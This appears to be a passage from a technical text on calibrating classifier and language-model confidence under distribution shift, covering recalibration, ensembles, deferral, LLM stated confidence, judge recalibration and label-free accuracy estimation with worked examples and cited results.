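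Another approach lowers confidence only for inputs that look unfamiliar. *TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. As the distance grows, it gives less weight to the classifier's logits and more to a fixed fallback distribution. It learns how quickly to adjust this balance using source data alone, which is possible because some source examples are already more unusual than others. Removing the most unusual examples from the fitting data generally hurt performance on shifted data more than removing the same number at random.

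They tested the method at the strongest level of corruption, with a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet. The ECEs, averaged over three runs, were:

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
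| Isotonic regression | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.022 | 0.113 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.039 | 0.273 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

Density-aware calibration also uses an input's unfamiliarity, but it raises the temperature instead of mixing in a fallback. On corrupted ImageNet images, it and the two older methods all did worse than no correction, as happened with EVA. TrustMix avoided that harm, but its ECE was statistically tied with the uncorrected network's. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustMix had the lowest average ECE, but at 0.192 it was still worse than Set B's, and its 95% interval overlapped with temperature scaling's. Its log loss on corrupted images was not consistently better than the other methods'. Ziomek and colleagues point out that the fallback assumes something about unfamiliar inputs that source data cannot confirm.

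### New labels, more networks or a person

Recalibrating on labelled shifted data is the most direct remedy, and it worked on every graph in Bahi's tests. It requires labels for a random sample of the data the classifier now receives. On data like Set B, the scaled confidence of the top answers (0.80) would have a standard error of about 0.05 with 100 labels and about 0.025 with 400. Isotonic regression needs more labels because it estimates the accuracy at each level separately. The analyst also needs some labels held out from fitting to check the result.

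The correction works only while the shift stays the same. A temperature fitted under heavy cloud will make the classifier underconfident when the sky clears, as the one fitted on Set B did on Source. If the conditions alternate and the system can recognise them, it can keep a temperature for each. Recalibration doesn't make any answer more accurate. After scaling on Set B, no answer reaches a confidence of 0.9, so a system with that threshold would send everything to a person, which is the cheapest choice under the costs given earlier.

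Ensembles need no labels from the shifted data, so you can build them before you know what the shift will be. They help when the members agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If one network gives "fox" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.15, the average is 0.55. They don't help when all the members make the same mistake.

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation and storage as one network, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five members gave most of the benefit. MC-dropout stores only one network but runs it many times for each input.

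Averaging can also make underconfidence worse. An ensemble's confidence is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower when they favour different classes, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If the members are already underconfident, as ConvNeXt is on ImageNet, averaging will probably widen the gap between accuracy and confidence on source data, so the ensemble's builders should fit a temperature to the averaged predictions.

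Deferring to a person requires no new labels or extra networks, but it does require enough staff and a confidence score that still ranks wrong answers below right ones. Suppose the person is always right and the system as a whole must reach 90% accuracy. On Source, the classifier can meet that target by handing over its 126 least confident answers out of 1,000. On Set B, it has to hand over 500. Recalibrating with temperature scaling wouldn't reduce that number, because in a two-class task it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

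Deferral stops working when the confidence ranking fails as well. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the average network's accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under grade-3 cloud and 0.15 at the heaviest grade. The researchers measured how much accuracy rose when a network declined its least confident 10% of answers. As the corruption grew, this gain fell to about zero, so a reviewer given those cases would have caught hardly more errors than one given a random 10%. They did not test real reviewers, who also make mistakes.

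| Remedy | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted on source data | A few hundred source labels | Strong shift, especially if T is below 1 |
| Temperature fitted on shifted data | A random labelled sample of current data | The shift changes again, or errors differ between groups |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks, and time to run them all | The members share the same mistakes |
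| Deferring to a person | Enough reviewers, and a useful ranking | Wrong answers are as confident as right ones |

A system that defers some cases to reviewers collects labels only for those cases. With a threshold of 0.9 on Set B, the labels would cover only the answers at 0.85 and below, but the largest group of errors is at 0.95, where nobody checks. To recalibrate the system, its operators should therefore also send the reviewers a random sample of the accepted answers.

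## Confidence from language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. It can be used as a classifier, to choose among fixed answers, or as a judge, to assess whether another answer is correct. An analyst can get a confidence from it in three common ways, which may give different values for the same answer.

### One question, three numbers

Take the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" with the options A Venus, B Mercury, C Mars and D Earth. Before the model answers, it has a probability for every possible next token. Suppose "B" has 0.60, "A" 0.15, "C" 0.04 and "D" 0.01, and the other 0.20 belongs to tokens that aren't options, such as "The". The analyst divides the top option's probability by the total for all four:

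confidence in B = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.75.

Option probabilities don't reliably measure a model's confidence if it reasons in writing first. Once it has written "so the answer is B", it assigns nearly all the probability to "B", however doubtful the reasoning was. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to compare option probabilities with stated confidence, but found that written reasoning biased the option probabilities.

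The second way is to prompt the model for the probability of each answer. It might output 0.95 for B, 0.05 for A, 0.05 for C and 0 for D. These add up to 1.05, so the analyst divides each by 1.05, which gives 0.90 for B. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities.

The third way is to ask the model the same question several times with random sampling switched on. If the answer is B in 8 of 10 runs, the confidence in B is 0.8. Each run can include its own reasoning, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one.

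### How each method changes the plots

The confidences that language models give are mostly a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 in their answers to questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 different values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were correct.

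The analyst should plot one point per stated confidence value, show the number of answers beside it, and pool only the rare values. Ordinary bins can mislead when many answers share a value that falls on a bin edge. Llama 4 Maverick gave a confidence of 90 for 35.6% of its answers, and 0.9 is usually a bin edge, so over a third of the data can change bins depending on which bin the software assigns that edge to.

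Some peaks in a confidence histogram come from how the analyst handles missing answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a refusal or unreadable response as a random answer with confidence 0.25, which adds to the bar at 0.25. Dropping such responses can remove many questions. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions that every model answered readably, which cut one set of logic questions from 230 to 86. The plots should show missing answers separately.

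Agreement among 10 samples takes at most 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the most frequent of four options it takes only eight, because at least 3 of the 10 samples must agree. Each value is also a noisy estimate of the model's probability of giving that answer. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of giving its favourite answer to each question in a set, and that answer is right on 90% of the questions. The model is calibrated, but all ten samples will agree on about 35% of the questions, and eight or fewer will agree on about 26%. Accuracy is 0.9 in both groups, so the curve is flat and the model looks overconfident at 1 and underconfident at 0.8. More samples per question reduce this effect.

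Option probabilities are continuous but can cluster near 1, so the top bin needs splitting. When Michael and colleagues compared option probabilities with stated confidences for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, fewer than 1% of the option probabilities were multiples of 0.05, and they tended to be higher than the stated confidences.

The wording of the question and the order of the options can change all three numbers. Dai and Wang changed only the scale and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' stated confidence still clustered near the top. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) sampled answers to paraphrased questions and found that Llama 2-Chat's answers depended more on the wording than those of Llama 2-Base, the same model before its training for conversation.

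A language model's confidence can depend on the order of the answer options. For example, a model might give Mercury 0.75 as option B but 0.55 as option D. If the right answer is usually B in the source data and D in the shifted data, the curve will move even if the questions are equally familiar to the model. The analyst should use the same wording for both datasets and either shuffle the options in both or average the probabilities for each question over several orders.

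### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The pre-trained model was close to calibrated on a subset of MMLU, and the post-trained model was significantly worse calibrated on the same subset.

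These plots differ from the binned curves in earlier sections. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options, so each question contributes four values, three of them for wrong answers. The horizontal axis starts at 0, and the report's text gives no ECE. Both plots use the same data, so they show the effect of changing the model rather than shifting the data.

Later work suggests that calibration depends on the type of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pre-trained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and one further trained to favour the better of two answers. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that only the first two stages minimise a proper score. It also found that pre-trained models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but underconfident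 when they reasoned first.

But a proper score doesn't guarantee calibration. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Between an early and a late step, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.028 to 0.063. Guo and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in image networks.

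The format of a conversation may also affect a model's confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. A judge model's confidence could therefore depend on whom the answer is attributed to.

In small models, stated confidence can be nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. Inside the models it studied,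 the signal that tracked accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that tracked stated confidence.

Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence usually had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than option probabilities. This is compatible with the finding on small models, which is about ranking rather than calibration.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a plan they had registered in advance. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. The average hides large differences between logic questions from a law school admission test (LSAT) and the easier SciQ:

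| Model | LSAT accuracy | LSAT confidence | SciQ accuracy | SciQ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GPT-o3 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's accuracy differs by 61 points between the two sets, but its confidence differs by only 6. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. People's confidence changes less than their accuracy does, so they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. GPT-o3 was underconfident on both sets.

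To vary only the difficulty, the researchers asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current minimum age. The models also had to state the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of 1 year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

Models sold as reasoning models did better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. They also rounded less, with 61% of their stated confidences being multiples of 5%, against 91% for the others. But DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of recalling the official life tables in about 71% of their responses, so memory may explain part of their advantage. The advantage also didn't extend to every task, as Claude Sonnet 4's LSAT result shows.

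In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

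The models' histograms of stated confidence differed sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its more confident answers were more often right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score (0.367), put nearly all its answers near 0.25 or above 0.8. The researchers conclude that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is thin. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tied for the best Brier score, which improves with accuracy as well as calibration.

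### Recalibrating judges across tasks

Developers often use a language model to grade answers, and may want to recalibrate its scores on one task and use it on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, September 2026) audited whether this works and whether a difference in accuracy between the tasks signals failure. Accuracy here means the share of candidate answers that are correct, and the model's score serves as its probability that an answer is correct.

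The audit covered eight tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension, summarising and coding, with 40 questions each. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B generated the answers. Thirteen judges scored them: eight with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, four with 7 to 9 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With eight tasks, there are 8 × 7 = 56 transfers from one task to another for each judge, or 728 in all. Repeating the test for the eight smaller judges on answers from Llama-3.2-1B added 448, making 1,176.

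For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted corrections on 24 source questions and tested them on 24 target questions. They estimated target accuracy from a separate 16 target questions. The same 16 labels could instead be used to fit a correction directly on the target, which made the comparison fair.

In theory, the accuracy gap does contain some information. If mean confidence equals accuracy on the source, then

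calibration error on the target ≥ accuracy gap − change in mean confidence,

with both differences taken as absolute values. From Source to Set B in the invented example, the gap is 0.141 and mean confidence doesn't change, so the error must be at least 0.141. From Source to Set A, accuracy and mean confidence both fall by 0.102, and the bound is 0. From Source to Set C, it is 0.222 − 0.102 = 0.120. In all three cases the bound happens to equal the ECE.

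A small gap does not show that a judge's scores are still calibrated on the target. Suppose a judge scores half the answers in each dataset 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and its scores are calibrated on the source and on one target. On a second target, the answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 0.5 on all three datasets, so the gap is 0 for both targets, but the calibration error is 0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

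Afrin and Shihab turned the bound into a test that can certify failure but not success. The test subtracts a margin from the bound to allow for sampling error. With 16 labels from each task, the margin is about 2.7, so the test could not have rejected anything, because no gap can exceed 1. With 1,024 labels from each, the margin is still about 0.33, and in simulations the test detected only 13% of harmful transfers.

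In practice, the gap was also a weak predictor of how much the Brier score changed after Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and on the second model's answers it was 0.09. If the gap and the outcome had been computed from the same labels, the first correlation would have been 0.44, so an analyst who reuses test labels could easily overrate the gap. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 target questions was a better predictor for both sets of answers.

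The corrections had these effects for the eight smaller judges on the first model's answers:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | ECE | Share of transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.393 | – |
| Temperature, source labels | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt, source labels | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Label-shift correction | +0.023 | 0.439 | 49% |
| Temperature, seven other tasks | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
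| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the target task were therefore more useful for fitting a correction than for warning of a problem. The best correction lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, but that is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would score by always answering 0.5. Much of the improvement may come from pulling extreme scores towards the middle.

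Better judges had less to gain from Platt scaling. The group with 7 to 9 billion parameters started at 0.299, and scaling fitted on source labels made its scores slightly worse on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Scaling made it worse by 0.052 when fitted on source labels and better by 0.052 when fitted on target labels, though this is only one judge.

Afrin and Shihab chose the Brier score and log loss as their main measures and ECE as a secondary one, because ECE depends on the bins and can reward a constant score. Splitting 24 test questions into four bins also leaves only six answers in each, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.16 in a bin where accuracy is near 0.5. A judge that scores a wrong answer 1 would have an infinite log loss, so the researchers capped scores just below 1, which limits the loss for that answer to 13.8. A few such answers can still dominate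 the average, and their weight depends on the cap.

The judges' scores may not be probabilities, because the prompt asked "how correct" an answer was, from "completely wrong" to "fully correct". A judge could give 0.5 to a half-right answer without meaning that it had a 50% chance of being correct. Unreadable responses from the judges were also scored 0.5, and one judge produced such responses 21% of the time. Rewording the prompt moved the overall rate between 2% and 11%, but the ranking of the main corrections stayed much the same.

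### New subjects or harder questions

People outside the developer usually don't know what data a language model was trained on, so "source data" has to mean the data used to fine-tune the model, fit a correction or check its confidence. By that definition, the judge transfers are true shifts, because a simple classifier could almost perfectly distinguish the questions in most pairs of tasks. The life-expectancy test changes only the difficulty. The gap between the LSAT and SciQ results reflects differences in both subject and difficulty, and no one fitted the models' confidence to either set.

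An October 2026 test by Xie and colleagues allows a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, took its confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters, and tested it on three other sets. For two of these, they also fine-tuned the model on the set's own training questions:

| Test questions | Accuracy, tuned on ARC-Easy | ECE, tuned on ARC-Easy | Accuracy, tuned on the same set | ECE, tuned on the same set |
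|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.928 | 0.065 | 0.928 | 0.065 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.798 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.172 |
| SciQ | 0.924 | 0.067 | 0.934 | 0.064 |
| CSQA | 0.721 | 0.254 | – | – |

The ECE nearly triples from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge, but almost all of the increase comes from harder questions rather than shift. The model tuned on ARC-Challenge itself has an ECE only 0.01 lower on that set, a difference within the sampling error for 1,172 questions. Both sets come from school science exams, and ARC-Challenge contains the questions that simple search and word-matching programs got wrong.

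SciQ comes from a different source, but its questions are about as easy for the model as ARC-Easy's, and the change of source did almost no harm. CSQA is the clearest case of shift. Its questions are about everyday common sense and have five options, while the fine-tuning used the letters A to D. CSQA also has the highest ECE, but without a model tuned on CSQA for comparison, the test can't show how much of that error comes from shift and how much from harder questions.

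If the model was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 0.99 on ARC-Easy, 0.98 on ARC-Challenge and 0.97 on CSQA. On that assumption, mean confidence barely changed from ARC-Easy to CSQA while accuracy fell by 21 points, much as on Set B.

Xie and colleagues' method reduces this overconfidence by keeping the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version. On ARC-Challenge, it had an ECE of 0.036 when tuned on that set and 0.093 when tuned on ARC-Easy, so the choice of training questions accounts for more than half of the second figure. In the ordinary model, overconfidence on hard questions was so large that it hid most of the effect of shift.

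## Subsets without labels

An accuracy curve requires labels, and an analyst often has none for the newest data. A hospital may collect scans from a new clinic in a week but wait months for the diagnoses, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. Without labels, the analyst can draw only the score distribution.

### Testing the scores for change

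The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two cumulative plots. Its statistic is the largest vertical distance between them:

D = max over c of |share of source confidences ≤ c − share of new confidences ≤ c|.

D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Between Source and Set A it is 0.30. Two samples from the same distribution also differ by chance, and with n and m examples, D exceeds about

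1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm))

in 5% of cases. For 1,000 examples from each set, this limit is 0.061, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the change from Source to Set A. With only 20 examples from Set A the limit would be 0.31, and a distance of 0.30 would not be significant. (When many confidences are tied, as here, the formula gives a limit that is somewhat too high.)

A D above the limit is evidence that the classifier now gives different confidences. The cause could be harder inputs, a different mix of classes, a class absent from the training data or a faulty camera. A small D is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A new kind of input that makes up 3% of otherwise unchanged data can't move D by more than 0.03, whatever confidences the classifier gives it.

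Analysts usually repeat such tests as data arrive, which produces false alarms. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated runs of 100 values from an unchanging distribution and tested the mean after the 20th value and after each later one. Although each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 23% of the runs raised at least one alarm. To fix this, they compare the confidences before and after every possible change point, and raise the threshold for an alarm over time so that the chance of a false alarm at each step stays constant.

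Even a real change in the scores may do no harm. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, and later gives half of them 0.55 and half 0.95. If it stays calibrated, D is 0.50 but accuracy is still 0.75, and users can now tell the good answers from the doubtful ones. D also has no sign, so a change from Set A to Source would give the same 0.30 as the reverse, although accuracy would rise by ten points instead of falling. With 100,000 examples in each dataset, a D of 0.007 is statistically significant, though hardly anyone would need to act on it.

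### Equal scores, unequal accuracy

Source and Set B have identical score distributions, but the classifier's accuracy is 0.852 on one and 0.711 on the other. Any method that uses only the scores must give the same estimate for both. An estimate halfway between, 0.78, would be wrong by 0.07 on each. Sets A and C also have identical score distributions, with accuracies of 0.750 and 0.630. More unlabelled data can't help, because the score distributions in each pair would remain identical.

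Having the inputs as well isn't enough to determine accuracy without an assumption about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even complete knowledge of the source data and the new inputs determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if it also determines the probability of each label given the input. Their example is data that could have come from either covariate shift or label shift.

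A smaller version of their example uses one symptom. Half of a clinic's patients have flu. Of these, 90% have a fever, compared with 20% of the others. A classifier that answers "flu" whenever a patient has a fever is right 85% of the time. At a second clinic, 27% of the patients have a fever, and nobody knows who has flu.

If the difference is label shift, fever is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without. Since 27% of the patients have a fever, 10% must have flu, and accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81. If the difference is covariate shift, a patient with a fever is as likely as before to have flu (82%), and a patient without a fever is as likely as before not to have flu (89%). Accuracy is then 0.27 × 0.82 + 0.73 × 0.89 = 0.87. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to choose between 0.81 and 0.87 using other information, such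 as the fact that the second clinic opened in summer.

### Three estimates of accuracy

The simplest estimate is average confidence:

estimated accuracy = mean confidence on the new data.

It assumes that the classifier is calibrated on the new data, or at least that overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out overall.

The second estimate, difference of confidences, comes from Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. The analyst measures how far mean confidence has fallen and subtracts the fall from the source accuracy. In its simplest form, which *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) also uses as a baseline, it is

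estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean new confidence).

Difference of confidences assumes that the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy stays the same on shifted data. If a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80 on source data, and its mean confidence falls to 0.75 on shifted data, the estimated accuracy is 0.75 using average confidence and 0.70 using difference of confidences.

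The full method replaces the assumption of a constant gap with a regression. The analyst corrupts labelled source images in several ways, records how far confidence and accuracy fall each time, and fits a line. If accuracy fell 1.5 times as much as confidence, a 0.10 drop in confidence on new data predicts a 0.15 drop in accuracy. The line is useful only if the new shift affects confidence and accuracy in much the same way as the artificial ones.

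*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) instead measures a separate source gap for each predicted class. Suppose a classifier is overconfident by 0.10 when it answers "fox" and calibrated on its other answers, and "fox" rises from 20% of its answers on the source data to 60% on the shifted data. The ordinary method subtracts 0.02 from the mean confidence, and the class-specific method subtracts 0.06.

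The third estimate is average thresholded confidence, from Garg and colleagues. It takes two steps:

1. On source data, find the threshold t at which the share of answers with confidence of at least t equals the accuracy.
2. On the new data, use the share of answers with confidence of at least t as the estimated accuracy.

On Source, no threshold matches 0.852 exactly. The nearest is 0.70, which 860 of the 1,000 answers reach. The estimates for the four sets are:

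| | Source | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.711 | 0.630 |
| Average confidence | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.750 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.852 | 0.750 | 0.852 | 0.750 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.860 | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.600 |

The first two estimates agree on every set because the classifier has no gap between confidence and accuracy on Source. They are right on Set A, where the classifier is still calibrated, and too high on Sets B and C. The threshold estimate is far too low on Set A and off by only 0.03 on Set C, but all three estimates are badly wrong on Set B.

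Average thresholded confidence assumes that there are as many wrong answers above the threshold as right answers below it, so that the two miscounts cancel. It doesn't assume calibration. Source has 95 wrong answers above the threshold and 87 right answers below it, which nearly cancel. Set A has 90 and 240, so the estimated number of right answers is 150 too low. Set C has 180 and 210, so the estimate is 30 too low. The method therefore works well when accuracy falls faster than confidence by about the right amount, which can't be checked without labels.

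### How well the estimates do

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 ImageNet networks on six natural shifts, including sketches and video frames. Estimating that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 0.23. Average confidence reduced this to 0.092, the simple difference of confidences to 0.072, and the regression, fitted on artificial corruptions, to 0.050. Several measures of how far the networks' internal features had moved did worse than average confidence on these shifts, although most had done better on artificial corruptions. On the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A, even the regression had an error of 0.389.

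Garg and colleagues compared the estimates on a wider range of data, after temperature scaling on source labels. These are some of their average absolute errors, in percentage points:

| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images and artwork | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
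| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 |

Living-17 has 17 classes of living things, and the last row tests the network on kinds it never saw in training. The threshold method did best in every row, but an error of 14.5 points is too large for most decisions. Using entropy instead of confidence reduced the error to 11.4 points.

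Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found nearly the reverse. They generated data with two input features and raised the share of hard inputs from 20% to 60% without changing the probability of a label given the input. They estimated the accuracy of seven kinds of classifier, such as random forests and boosted trees, on batches of 500. After recalibration on source data, the estimates in the task with a straight class boundary were off by an average of 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for difference of confidences and 4.9 for average thresholded confidence.

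Both results fit the running example. Garg and colleagues mostly tested neural networks on shifts that tend to cause overconfidence, as on Set C. Most of the classifiers in the later study stayed close to calibrated, as on Set A. Across the classifiers and levels of shift, the error of average confidence correlated with the calibration error at 0.98.

Good calibration on source data did not guarantee that average confidence would match accuracy after a shift. In a second task, where the true boundary was a circle, recalibrated logistic regression had a calibration error of only 0.1 points before the shift. At the strongest shift, its accuracy was 51.8%, and average confidence overestimated it by about 27 points. A straight boundary can't separate a circle from its surroundings, so the model's confidences were right only on average over easy and hard inputs, and the shift changed the mix of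 those inputs. For boosted trees, average confidence was off by about 1 point.

Difference of confidences gives a better estimate than average confidence when the gap on the shifted data has the same sign as the gap on source data and is more than half as large. It is therefore too strong to say, as Kivimäki and colleagues also do, that it must do worse whenever the gap shrinks. The underconfident model in the earlier section on bad calibration had signed gaps of −0.09 on source data, −0.06 under mild shift and +0.02 under strong shift. Under the mild shift, average confidence is wrong by 0.06 and difference of confidences by 0.03. Under the strong shift, the errors are 0.02 and 0.11.

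Their main theoretical result is that average confidence is unbiased if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, and that its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They also give it a confidence interval. Like Bröcker and Smith's consistency bars, it treats each answer as right with a probability equal to its confidence. The number of right answers then follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is a binomial distribution generalised to answers with different probabilities. The standard deviation of the accuracy is

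√(sum over i of cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)) / n,

where cᵢ is the confidence of answer i. For Set A this is 0.013, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.725 to 0.775. In simulations with calibrated scores, such intervals contained the true accuracy of the batch about 95% of the time.

For Set B, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.83 to 0.87, but the actual accuracy is 0.711. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for errors in the confidences, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the estimate is good.

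### Precision, recall and class frequencies

When one class is rare, accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends average confidence to precision, the share of positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The method uses the probabilities to estimate how many positive and negative answers are right and how many are wrong.

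The spam filter described earlier gave 100 of Monday's 1,000 e-mails a spam probability of 0.9 and the other 900 a probability of 0.1. If these probabilities are calibrated, about 90 of the 100 flagged e-mails and 90 of the other 900 are spam. Estimated precision is 90/100, or 0.90, and estimated recall is 90/180, or 0.50. On Tuesday the filter gave 400 e-mails a probability of 0.9 and the other 600 a probability of 0.1, so estimated recall is 360/420, or 0.86. Estimated accuracy is 0.90 on both days.

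Kivimäki and colleagues tested this on eight real datasets, using boosted trees and batches of 500. Without shift, the reported errors in estimated accuracy were at most 0.41 percentage points. These seem to be errors of the average over 1,000 batches, because chance alone would move a single batch's accuracy by about a point or more on most of the datasets. On shifted data, seven of the eight errors were between 0.05 and 6.2 points. The eighth, on data from the ASSISTments tutoring system, was 31.6 points. Accuracy there fell from 94.2% to 58.6%, while the estimate was still about 90%.

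A good estimate of one measure can also hide bad estimates of others. On shifted data about high blood pressure, the estimate of F1, which combines precision and recall, was off by only 0.08 points. The estimates of precision and recall were off by 11.4 and 6.4 points, but these errors cancelled out in F1.

Class frequencies are another quantity that an analyst can estimate without labels, if the shift is label shift. In the earlier label-shift example, the classifier labelled 80% of the actual positives and 20% of the actual negatives "positive", and 26% of its answers on the shifted data were "positive". The share of positives is therefore

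(0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10,

which is correct. The analyst can then adjust the odds as before. Under covariate shift the same formula could give a wrong share, as it would have at the second flu clinic.

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that calibration, estimating class frequencies and predicting accuracy under shift are equivalent, meaning that a perfect method for any one of them would solve the other two. Averaging calibrated probabilities for the new data gives the class frequencies and the accuracy. Conversely, a method that gave the correct accuracy for any group of answers could be applied to only the answers at confidence 0.95 to get that point of the curve. Moreo adapts methods from each field to the other two and finds that they are often competitive. The equivalence also means that predicting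 accuracy in general is no easier than calibrating a classifier on data without labels.

### Labelling a check sample

A small labelled sample can distinguish Source from Set B, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. The analyst should take most of the sample from the predictions with the highest confidence. Users rely on those predictions without checking them, and testing them takes the fewest labels because the standard error is smallest when accuracy is near 1.

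Suppose the analyst can afford 200 labels for a set like Set B, and draws 100 at random from the answers at 0.95 and 25 from each of the four lower levels. If the source curve still holds, about 95 of the first 100 answers are right, with a standard error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100) = 0.022.

Ten or more errors would then occur by chance in about 3% of samples. Set B would produce about 20 errors, so a rule that raises an alarm at ten would detect it more than 99% of the time. The source accuracy at this level is also an estimate, based on 500 answers, but that uncertainty only increases the standard error of the difference to 0.024.

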